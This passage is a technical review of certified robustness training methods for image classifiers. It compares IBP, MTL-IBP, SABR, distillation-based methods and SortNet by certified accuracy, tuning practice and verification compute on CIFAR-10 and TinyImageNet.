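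Kaulen and colleagues say in their conference summary that earlier evaluations underestimated the older methods in particular. CROWN-IBP's result at 2/255 fits this claim. But on TinyImageNet, both SABR and MTL-IBP gained more certified accuracy from the new search than IBP and CROWN-IBP did.

These changes could also have come from new code rather than new settings. To check this, Kaulen and colleagues retrained models in their own library with the published CIFAR-10 settings. At 2/255, IBP reached 53.21% certified accuracy, compared with 52.85% in the original paper, so the library doesn't seem to inflate results. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 32.33%, down from 34.64% in the original paper. That drop is larger than any gap between IBP and the hybrids at that radius, though Kaulen and colleagues call the differences negligible. Their certified accuracies at 8/255 may be a little low for reasons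 unrelated to tuning.

### Which method leads where

The table gives the two ends of each method's front in the 2026 search, again with clean accuracy first:

| Benchmark | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
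| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

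Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. When they retrained their networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5. This threshold is lenient for comparing two single runs, because if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

At 2/255, the combined front consists entirely of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR leads on clean accuracy, and the two are effectively tied on certified accuracy, with MTL-IBP ahead by only 0.12 points. On TinyImageNet, the combined front again contains only these two methods. MTL-IBP's best network has 1.8 points higher certified accuracy than SABR's, but 0.9 points lower clean accuracy.

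At 8/255, all four methods appear on the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP at the end with the highest clean accuracy and SABR and MTL-IBP at the end with the highest certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy exceeds IBP's by 0.39 points, which is below the threshold.

The gain in clean accuracy at this radius depends on the networks compared. The IBP network with 50.98% clean accuracy is 3.2 points behind the MTL-IBP network in the first table. Another IBP network has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, which halves that gap and lowers certified accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

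The ranking of the methods at 8/255 can also change with the random seed. In the 2025 benchmark's main results, STAPS had the lowest certified accuracy of the four hybrids. When Mao and colleagues averaged over three seeds, it had the highest, at 35.32%. The averages for IBP and the four hybrids were all between 34.89% and 35.32%.

### Tuning on the test images

All three sources report accuracy on the same test images used to choose their settings, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. To measure this effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches, choosing the settings on a random fifth of the training images and using the test images only for the final evaluation.

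These searches produced worse fronts than tuning on the test images did. At 2/255, every method's front lay entirely below its test-tuned one, and at 8/255 this was usually true. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. Some of the drop could instead come from training the networks on only four fifths of the data, which would probably make them worse.

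The inflation affects both IBP and the hybrids, so it mostly cancels in the difference between their accuracies. The hybrids have a few more settings to tune, which could inflate their results slightly more. But that extra inflation would have to exceed eight points to remove the gain at 2/255.

There is some evidence that the hybrids lose little certified accuracy when tuning relies less on the test images. De Palma and colleagues chose α for one MTL-IBP network on held-out training images, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 63.33%, compared with 63.24% for the network in their main results. The other settings were still tuned on the test images, so this only checks the choice of α.

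### Why the gain disappears at 8/255

MTL-IBP mixes adversarial training with IBP training, so it can gain most when adversarial training produces a much more robust network than IBP does. The figures from Mao and colleagues suggest that this is the case at the small radii only. The table compares the accuracy of IBP-trained and PGD-trained networks under strong attacks with MTL-IBP's certified gain over IBP:

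| Benchmark | IBP under attack | PGD under attack | Difference | Certified gain of MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.10% | 72.41% | 16.31 | +8.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.84% | 33.16% | 13.32 | +7.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.48% | 35.93% | 0.45 | +0.13 |

At the small radii, MTL-IBP turns a little over half of the difference into certified accuracy. At 8/255, there is almost no difference. The PGD network still has much higher clean accuracy at this radius (78.71% against 48.51%), which fits with the hybrids' remaining gain being in clean accuracy.

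MNIST follows the same pattern. At a radius of 0.3, IBP is slightly more robust under attack than PGD, and in the 2026 search it certified 94.00% of the images, compared with 93.73% for MTL-IBP.

This can't be the whole explanation, because EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues also tested, had 42.48% accuracy under attack at 8/255, seven points more than IBP. A hybrid would also have to make that robustness provable, which is harder at the larger radius.

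Mao and colleagues measured how closely IBP's bounds match the best possible box around the network's outputs. At the small radii, the networks with the loosest IBP bounds had the highest certified accuracy, because a complete verifier could make up for the looseness. At the large radii, the relationship was not as clear, and loosening the bounds in the wrong way lowered certified accuracy. The hybrids therefore can't relax the bounds as much at 8/255, which is consistent with the much larger α that MTL-IBP needs there.

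Different networks certify different images, so the limit of about 35% doesn't seem to come from a fixed set of images that no method can certify. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks for 8/255 certified each test image. All six certified the same 22.7% of the images, and 47.9% were certified by at least one, although no single network certified more than 35.4%. Part of this variation may come from random differences between training runs.

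SortNet, a different architecture designed to be robust to small changes in any pixel, has also passed 35% on the same benchmark. De Palma and colleagues list its accuracy at 8/255 as 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean. SortNet does much worse than the hybrids on the other two benchmarks, with 56.94% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

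## Does the accuracy gain depend on expensive verification?

With its published settings, MTL-IBP improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 only under a complete verifier. CROWN alone certifies more images for an IBP-trained network than for one trained with MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, most of the gain remains with quick bounds. Most of it probably also remains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 if the settings are tuned for quick bounds from the start.

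### Why quick bounds fail on hybrid networks

Hybrid training narrows the intervals over the whole allowed box less than IBP training does, so more of them still contain zero and more ReLUs stay unstable. Müller and colleagues counted about three times as many unstable ReLUs in a SABR network as in an IBP network.

One unstable ReLU is enough to defeat a quick bound. Suppose the correct class outscores the wrong one by the margin

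$$m(x)=0.7+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 0, so the network is right everywhere in the interval. IBP takes the lower limit of the first ReLU (0) and the upper limit of the second (2), and gets −0.3. CROWN uses the fact that the second ReLU is always on, but it has to replace the first with a line below it, the constant 0. That gives 0.2 − x/2, which is also −0.3 at x = 1, so neither method proves that the network is right throughout the interval.

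A complete verifier splits the problem at x = 0. On the right half, the first ReLU equals x and the margin is 0.2 + x/2. On the left half, the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.2 − x/2. Both margins are at least 0.2, which completes the proof.

The verifier that De Palma and colleagues used tries methods that need less compute before it starts splitting. It runs IBP and CROWN first. If they fail, it tightens the limits on the unstable ReLUs with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes the slope of each lower line. In the example, a slope of 1/2 would give the exact answer of 0.2 without any split. If α-CROWN also fails, the verifier starts splitting, for up to 1,800 seconds per image.

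Tighter bounds can't remove every unstable ReLU, because many switch between on and off within the input box. Mao and colleagues checked this by passing 50 random inputs from each box through their networks and counting the ReLUs that were on for some inputs and off for others. For the certifiably trained networks, the share of such ReLUs was very close to the upper bound from IBP.

Splitting can take a lot of compute because each unstable ReLU can double the number of combinations. In the cost model of *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a quick verifier needs a fixed number of passes, while a complete one may have to repeat them for each combination. Real verifiers usually need much less compute than this worst case because quick bounds close most branches early.

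### Accuracy by type of verifier

Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN and a PGD attack. The last column is the difference between the two results, which is the share of images that CROWN can't prove robust and PGD can't break. Only a stronger verifier or attack could settle these images.

| CIFAR-10 radius | Training method | Certified by CROWN | Correct under PGD | Left open |
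|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.3% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.9% |
| | SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.8% |
| | MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.7% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.3% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.6% |
| | SABR | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.7% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP and SABR have lower certified accuracy than IBP when CROWN is the verifier, by three and seven points respectively. Both hybrids are much more accurate than IBP under attack, but CROWN leaves more than four times as many images unresolved for them as for IBP.

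De Palma and colleagues' own MTL-IBP networks show how much a complete verifier recovers. "CROWN or IBP" means the better of the two bounds for each image:

| Benchmark | Complete verifier | CROWN or IBP | IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.24% | 51.35% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.44% | 34.64% | 34.64% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.09% | 23.65% | 0.11% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 12.13% | 10.87% | 1.41% |

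The complete verifier adds 11.9 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and at most 2.4 points on the other benchmarks. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP follow the same pattern. Exp-IBP depends on complete verification the most at 2/255, where its certified accuracy falls from 61.65% to 47.87% without it.

On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reaches 23.65% certified accuracy with quick bounds, well above the 19.82% that Mao and colleagues' IBP network reached with a complete verifier. On ImageNet64, MTL-IBP with quick bounds also beats the best earlier result in De Palma and colleagues' comparison, 9.54%. A small radius therefore doesn't by itself make a hybrid dependent on branch and bound. IBP alone is useless for verifying the TinyImageNet network, but CROWN, also a quick verifier, proves nine tenths of what the complete verifier can.

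Kaulen and colleagues' search is a better test of what hybrids can do with quick bounds at 2/255 than the published settings are, because it tuned every method for clean accuracy and for certified accuracy under quick verifiers. De Palma and colleagues chose the published settings for a complete verifier, and a weaker verifier needs a larger over-approximation coefficient.

With quick verification at 2/255, the front for the hybrid, MTL-IBP, covers an area of 0.482, and IBP's covers 0.399. After complete verification, the networks that Kaulen and colleagues list from the two fronts cover about 0.527 and 0.421. MTL-IBP's lead with quick verification is therefore roughly four fifths of its lead after complete verification (0.083 compared with 0.106).

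The areas also imply a rough minimum for certified accuracy, because the area under a front can't exceed its highest clean accuracy multiplied by its highest certified accuracy. If clean accuracy on the MTL-IBP front peaked at 81.54%, as it did after complete verification, then quick bounds must have certified at least 59% of the images on some network. The best IBP network reached 55.99% with a complete verifier. The 59% figure is inferred, not measured, but a clean accuracy peak of 85% would still imply a minimum of nearly 57%.

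### Verification time against training time

Kaulen and colleagues verified the networks on each front with αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares the total verification time with the time for the 300-run search that produced the networks:

| Benchmark | Method | Seconds per image | Networks verified | Verification, total hours | Search, total hours |
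|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 7.4 | 11 | 226 | 96 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 10 | 752 | 318 |
| | SABR | 52.0 | 11 | 1,590 | 227 |
| | MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 10 | 1,315 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 13.7 | 13 | 494 | 159 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 9.1 | 8 | 202 | 457 |
| | SABR | 15.5 | 12 | 518 | 297 |
| | MTL-IBP | 11.7 | 12 | 391 | 340 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 16.3 | 9 | 408 | 758 |
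| | CROWN-IBP | 15.1 | 5 | 210 | 1,568 |
| | SABR | 45.7 | 7 | 888 | 1,495 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.4 | 2 | 208 | 1,577 |

The totals understate the imbalance between training and verification, because the search trained 300 networks per method and the verifier checked at most 13 of them. At 2/255, verifying one MTL-IBP network on the 10,000 test images takes about 131 GPU-hours, nearly 170 times as long as training it. Verifying an IBP network takes about 21 hours. Compared with IBP, MTL-IBP adds about 28 minutes of training and 111 hours of verification per network, so verification accounts for nearly all of the extra compute behind the published accuracy.

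At 8/255 the differences in verification time are small and partly reversed. SABR networks take slightly longer to verify than IBP networks, but MTL-IBP networks take less time. Quick bounds settle most images at this radius, whatever the training method. The averages also depend on which networks make up each front. IBP's front at 8/255 includes a network with 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, trained with about three quarters of the final weight on the clean loss. Networks like this probably have wider intervals, which could explain why IBP's average is higher than MTL-IBP's.

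The pattern at 2/255 also holds on the four other convolutional networks in the study, which Kaulen and colleagues verified with a 300-second limit. Hybrids took 3.0 to 6.7 times as long per image as IBP. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with the same limit, MTL-IBP took 55 seconds per image, SABR 4.8 and IBP 3.2. MTL-IBP had no advantage in certified accuracy there, so longer verification doesn't always come with higher certified accuracy.

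All these times come from αβ-CROWN in its standard configuration. Kaulen and colleagues did not tune it because tuning might have favoured one training method, but they note that tuning greatly affects its performance. Tuning could therefore shorten verification without any change to the networks.

### Cutting the time limit

Kaulen and colleagues then tested how much of this compute is needed to compare methods. On CIFAR-10, they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. At 2/255, the total fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but in these examples it is 6.3-fold and 7.0-fold. The shorter limit still recovered most of the networks on the original fronts.

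Most of the time saved by the shorter limit had been spent on a small share of the images. Based on the two MTL-IBP totals, verification must have taken more than 100 seconds for between 4.4% and 7.5% of the images. With the shorter limit, a hybrid network takes about 21 hours to verify, the same as an IBP network with the full limit. Verifying the hybrid network still takes about 26 times as long as training it.

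On TinyImageNet, the fronts needed a limit of 250 seconds, which saved less time: MTL-IBP's total fell from 208 to 119 hours and SABR's from 888 to 445. The verifier could process only 16 subproblems at a time on these networks, compared with 1,024 on CIFAR-10, so it probably made less progress per second.

This test shows that a short limit is enough to identify good settings, but the fronts still shift towards higher certified accuracy as the limit grows, and Kaulen and colleagues recommend long limits for the final figures in a paper. Raising the limit far beyond 1,000 seconds would add less. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 had 64.41% certified accuracy and 67.69% accuracy under attack, so unlimited verification could add at most 3.3 points. For IBP, the difference was 0.1 points.

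Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should design training methods for verification that needs little compute, instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images. Their main concern is that a fair comparison already takes so much compute that it may exclude groups without large clusters. They add that long limits do little to help distinguish between methods.

The TinyImageNet results support this proposal by showing that a hybrid can beat IBP even when verified with quick bounds alone. The case is weaker at 2/255, where complete verification proves robustness for more than a thousand test images that CROWN cannot verify. Training the network for verification with CROWN would recover some of them, but this requires a larger coefficient, which tends to lower clean accuracy.

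Faster verifiers would also reduce the hours. Konstantin Kaulen contributed test problems for this purpose, built from six MTL-IBP networks, to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). When he and his colleagues ran αβ-CROWN on all 60,000 verification tasks for these networks, 2,994 tasks reached the 1,000-second limit and alone accounted for about 830 hours of running time. The competition problems combine moderately difficult images with some that αβ-CROWN could not decide.

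## Can the added compute be reduced or better spent?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of MTL-IBP's training compute goes to extra attack steps that add only about 0.6 points of certified accuracy, so spending that compute differently might improve results more. One alternative is to train a second network with attacks alone and let the certified network learn from it.

### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

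Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce what a teacher network computes. PGD-trained networks are attractive teachers because of their high accuracy. They are hard to verify, but this matters little because the verifier only has to check the student.

CC-DIST, the method De Palma proposes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, makes the student match the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer. Let t_i be the teacher's feature i on the clean image and h_i the student's on the attacked image. IBP gives the student's feature the limits l_i and u_i over the whole box. CC-DIST mixes these limits with h_i, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss:

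$$a_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha l_i,\qquad b_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha u_i$$

It then penalizes the distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end of this interval. With w features, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC}+\frac{5}{w}\sum_i\max\big\{(a_i-t_i)^2,\,(b_i-t_i)^2\big\}$$

Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 0.8, and IBP's limits are 0 and 3. At α = 0.01 the mixed interval is [0.792, 0.822] and the squared distance is 0.04, so the student mainly has to copy the feature. At α = 0.5 the interval is [0.4, 1.9] and the squared distance is 0.81, most of which comes from the loose upper limit.

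The attack and the IBP limits are already part of the CC-IBP loss. The only new computation in a step is therefore a forward pass through the teacher, about a third of a full pass. Training the teacher takes more. De Palma timed each part on one RTX 8000 GPU. The accuracy gains over CC-IBP in the last two columns are differences between the means of six runs:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-DIST | Teacher | Total increase in training time | Clean gain | Certified gain |
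|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.4 h | 4.5 h | 0.6 h | 17% | +1.76 | +0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 h | 4.6 h | 0.6 h | 17% | +1.05 | +0.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 14.6 h | 15.1 h | 9.6 h | 70% | +2.55 | +1.16 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 86.0 h | 89.7 h | 30.3 h | 39% | +2.21 | +0.56 |

Only the certified gain at 8/255 is within the noise. Distillation also works with other losses. Added to MTL-IBP, it raised certified accuracy by 0.88 points at 2/255 and 0.89 on TinyImageNet. At 2/255, distillation is therefore a better use of compute than a longer attack, which improved MTL-IBP less and lengthened training by about 60%.

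The student takes longer to verify, though. De Palma estimates 30 hours for a CC-DIST network at 2/255 and 20 hours for a CC-IBP network, based on the first 500 test images. The extra 10 hours far exceed the 43 minutes added to training.

The teacher has to be robust as well as accurate. With an ordinarily trained teacher, the student at 2/255 kept its clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of CC-IBP with no teacher. On TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher was more accurate than the CNN7 teacher, both on clean images and under attack, but its student had lower clean and certified accuracy. De Palma trained the larger teacher for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for CNN7, so this isn't strong evidence against large teachers.

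### Matching outputs instead of features

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez del Rincón and Sharma introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has a simpler loss. It keeps MTL-IBP's weighted average but replaces the attack loss with a distillation loss. Let p_i be the probability that the teacher gives class i on the clean image, and q_i the probability that the student gives it on the attacked image. The loss is

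$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{ver}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Its slope with respect to the student's score for class i is q_i − p_i. For the ordinary attack loss, the slope for the correct class is q_i − 1.

If the teacher and the student both assign the correct class a probability of 70%, the student on the attacked image, then the distillation loss has zero slope with respect to that class's score. The attack loss still has a slope of −0.3, and training on it keeps raising the score however large the margin becomes. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother. A finite target may also conflict less with the IBP loss, because larger margins tend to require larger weights, which widen the intervals.

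A step with k attack steps takes about k + 3⅓ passes, a third of a pass more than MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues measured these times on a slice of an A100, a partition that works as a smaller GPU:

| Benchmark | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 7.4 h | 72.5 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 4.4 h | 9.9 h |
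| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 24.9 h | 42.8 h |

The training times don't seem to include training the teachers, most of which came already trained from the 2025 benchmark. Teachers don't need long training, at least at 8/255. Students of teachers trained for 30 epochs reached 35.61% and 35.84% certified accuracy there, depending on the attack used to train the teacher, compared with 35.21% and 35.60% for students of teachers trained for 240 epochs.

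### A new loss or more tuning?

Retuning an old loss can raise certified accuracy as much as switching to a new one. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in their comparison on all three benchmarks, but they took their MTL-IBP baseline from the 2025 benchmark. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, a retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, about 2.5 points above AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the best retuned MTL-IBP networks by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255.

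That search took about 1,600 GPU-hours on TinyImageNet, far more than training a teacher. Melis and colleagues did little tuning and chose α by hand, guided by quantities such as the share of unstable ReLUs and the share of images that IBP could certify. AD-CERT might also improve with a full search, so the TinyImageNet result doesn't show that MTL-IBP is the better loss.

Some tuning, such as lowering CC-IBP's α, adds no compute to a training step. On ImageNet64, De Palma lowered α from 0.05 to 0.005, and the network reached 25.94% clean and 13.69% certified accuracy without a teacher. The best earlier network trained with an expressive loss had 22.73% and 13.30%. This supports the earlier suspicion that the original α was too high for this dataset, but De Palma also doubled the number of features from 512 to 1,024, so α may not explain the whole gain.

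Random variation also limits the evidence for AD-CERT at 8/255. Over three seeds, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78%, with a spread of 0.15 points. MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% in the same code, but its spread of 0.90 points was larger than the gap between the two methods. CC-DIST averaged 34.68%, with a spread of 0.32 points. Melis and colleagues report no repeated runs at the smaller radii, where hybrids can gain more.

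### Which form of distillation works better?

To isolate the effect of the distillation loss, Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST in their own code with the same teachers and settings as AD-CERT. The table gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent. The last column shows what De Palma obtained with CC-DIST's own settings:

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, shared settings | CC-DIST, shared settings | CC-DIST, own settings |
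|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.20 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38 / 27.68 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

With shared settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than CC-DIST's at 2/255 and 4.1 points higher on TinyImageNet. But on both benchmarks, CC-DIST scores more than four points lower here than in De Palma's own runs, so most of the gap comes from something other than the choice between features and outputs.

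Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST could narrow the gap, and say the main remaining difference from De Palma's setup is the teacher. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-DIST's certified accuracy varied by only 1.1 points. Unless the choice of teacher matters much more at small radii, it can't explain a drop of over four points.

De Palma's own test of output matching gave the opposite result. At 2/255, output matching reached 63.65% certified accuracy, compared with 64.60% for feature matching. De Palma's test compared the teacher's outputs with CC-IBP's mixture of attacked scores and IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT compares them with the attacked scores alone. Melis and colleagues think keeping the teacher separate from the bounds is an advantage, which would explain why the two results differ.

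When each method uses its own settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher and CC-DIST's clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher. Melis and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image, and De Palma allowed 600, which may account for part of AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy.

### When extra attack steps help

AD-CERT and CC-DIST both use eight attack steps at a radius of 2/255, but one step at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. On MNIST, AD-CERT uses ten steps at a radius of 0.1 and one at 0.3. These settings largely follow earlier work, and neither paper tests the effect of changing only the number of steps.

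In the original hybrid papers, going from one step to eight helped both SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 but didn't help MTL-IBP at 8/255.

The training time added by extra attack steps depends on the code. For CC-IBP, De Palma's timings work out to 98 seconds per epoch with eight steps and 62 with one, a ratio of 1.6. For AD-CERT, the times are 166 and 66 seconds, a ratio of 2.5. Both ratios compare a run at 2/255 with one at 8/255, so differences in the schedule may also contribute.

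The over-approximation coefficient, which sets how MTL-IBP weights the attack and IBP losses, may explain why extra attack steps help only at the smaller radius. Nearly all of the weight is on the attack loss at 2/255, so the strength of the attack matters more there than at 8/255, where half of the weight is on the IBP loss.

By this reasoning, extra attack steps should also help on TinyImageNet, where α is similarly small. The retuned MTL-IBP network used seven steps there, but the search changed many other settings too. Retraining that network with a one-step attack would show whether the other six steps are worth their compute.

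Cutting the bound's compute would save less, because the bound takes only two passes. Replacing it with ForwAbs also produced networks that IBP can't certify at 8/255.

### Wider networks

More compute could also go into a larger network. Mao and colleagues studied how tight IBP's bounds are and found that certified accuracy improved with wider networks but not with deeper ones.

Width has two opposing effects. At initialization, the tightness of IBP's bounds falls polynomially with width, compared with exponentially with depth. IBP training then tightens the bounds, and a narrow network is then at a disadvantage because its layers have to compress many values into a few. Mao and colleagues show for linear networks that this compression makes even the best possible box bounds imprecise.

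The gains in accuracy are small. De Palma's list of earlier results includes a SABR network from this study with 79.89% clean and 63.28% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% in the original SABR paper. If this network is the double-width CNN7, like the study's IBP network, doubling the width raised both accuracies by about half a percentage point.

In Kaulen and colleagues' searches, the double-width network took about 1.75 times as long to train with SABR or MTL-IBP as the standard one, and the ratio would probably be higher on a slower GPU. Distillation gained more at this radius and added only 17% to training time. The nine-layer network took almost 1.5 times as long as the standard one, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest the extra depth wouldn't help.

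### SortNet: robustness from the architecture

At 8/255, none of these changes raises a ReLU network's certified accuracy much above 35%. SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), reaches 40.39%. Its design makes it 1-Lipschitz, which means that no output score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel.

Certification then needs only one forward pass. If every pixel can change by at most ε, each score can change by at most ε, and the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. An image is therefore provably safe at 8/255 if the correct class leads by more than 16/255. Training a SortNet requires no interval bounds, and verifying it requires no branch and bound. By comparison, verifying an MTL-IBP network at this radius takes about 32 GPU-hours.

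A ReLU network can also be 1-Lipschitz if its weights are small enough, but it then can't closely approximate even simple functions, such as the maximum of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some datasets with d yes-or-no inputs, this prevents any such network from certifying a radius above 1/(2d), although other 1-Lipschitz functions achieve 1/2. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.005.

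SortNet builds such functions into each neuron. The neuron sorts the values it receives and adds them up with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from one to the next. With ρ = 1/2, the largest value gets half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. With ρ = 0, the neuron returns the largest value. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either, so the weighted sum can't change by more than ε.

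Sorting the values in every neuron would be slow, so training estimates the weighted sum by randomly keeping each value with probability 1 − ρ and taking the largest one kept. On average, this estimate equals the weighted sum.

Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting training as "free" because each step takes about as much compute as in ordinary training. But they trained for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. At one pass per step, that is 3,000 passes over the training set, nearly three times the 1,040 for De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 8/255. A shorter run of 1,800 epochs still reached 39.81%, with about 1.7 times MTL-IBP's passes. These estimates are based on epoch counts, and clock times could differ because GPUs are designed for matrix multiplication rather than for taking maxima.

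SortNet's advantage doesn't carry over to the smaller radii:

| Benchmark | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | CC-DIST, clean | CC-DIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 28.17% | 13.96% |

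At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SortNet's certified accuracy is close to that of plain IBP training. On ImageNet64, Zhang and colleagues beat the previous best result with 1/22 of the training time, but the hybrids have since done much better than both.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255, because distillation barely raised their certified accuracy there. An attack-trained teacher might still help a 1-Lipschitz network, but De Palma leaves that combination to future work.
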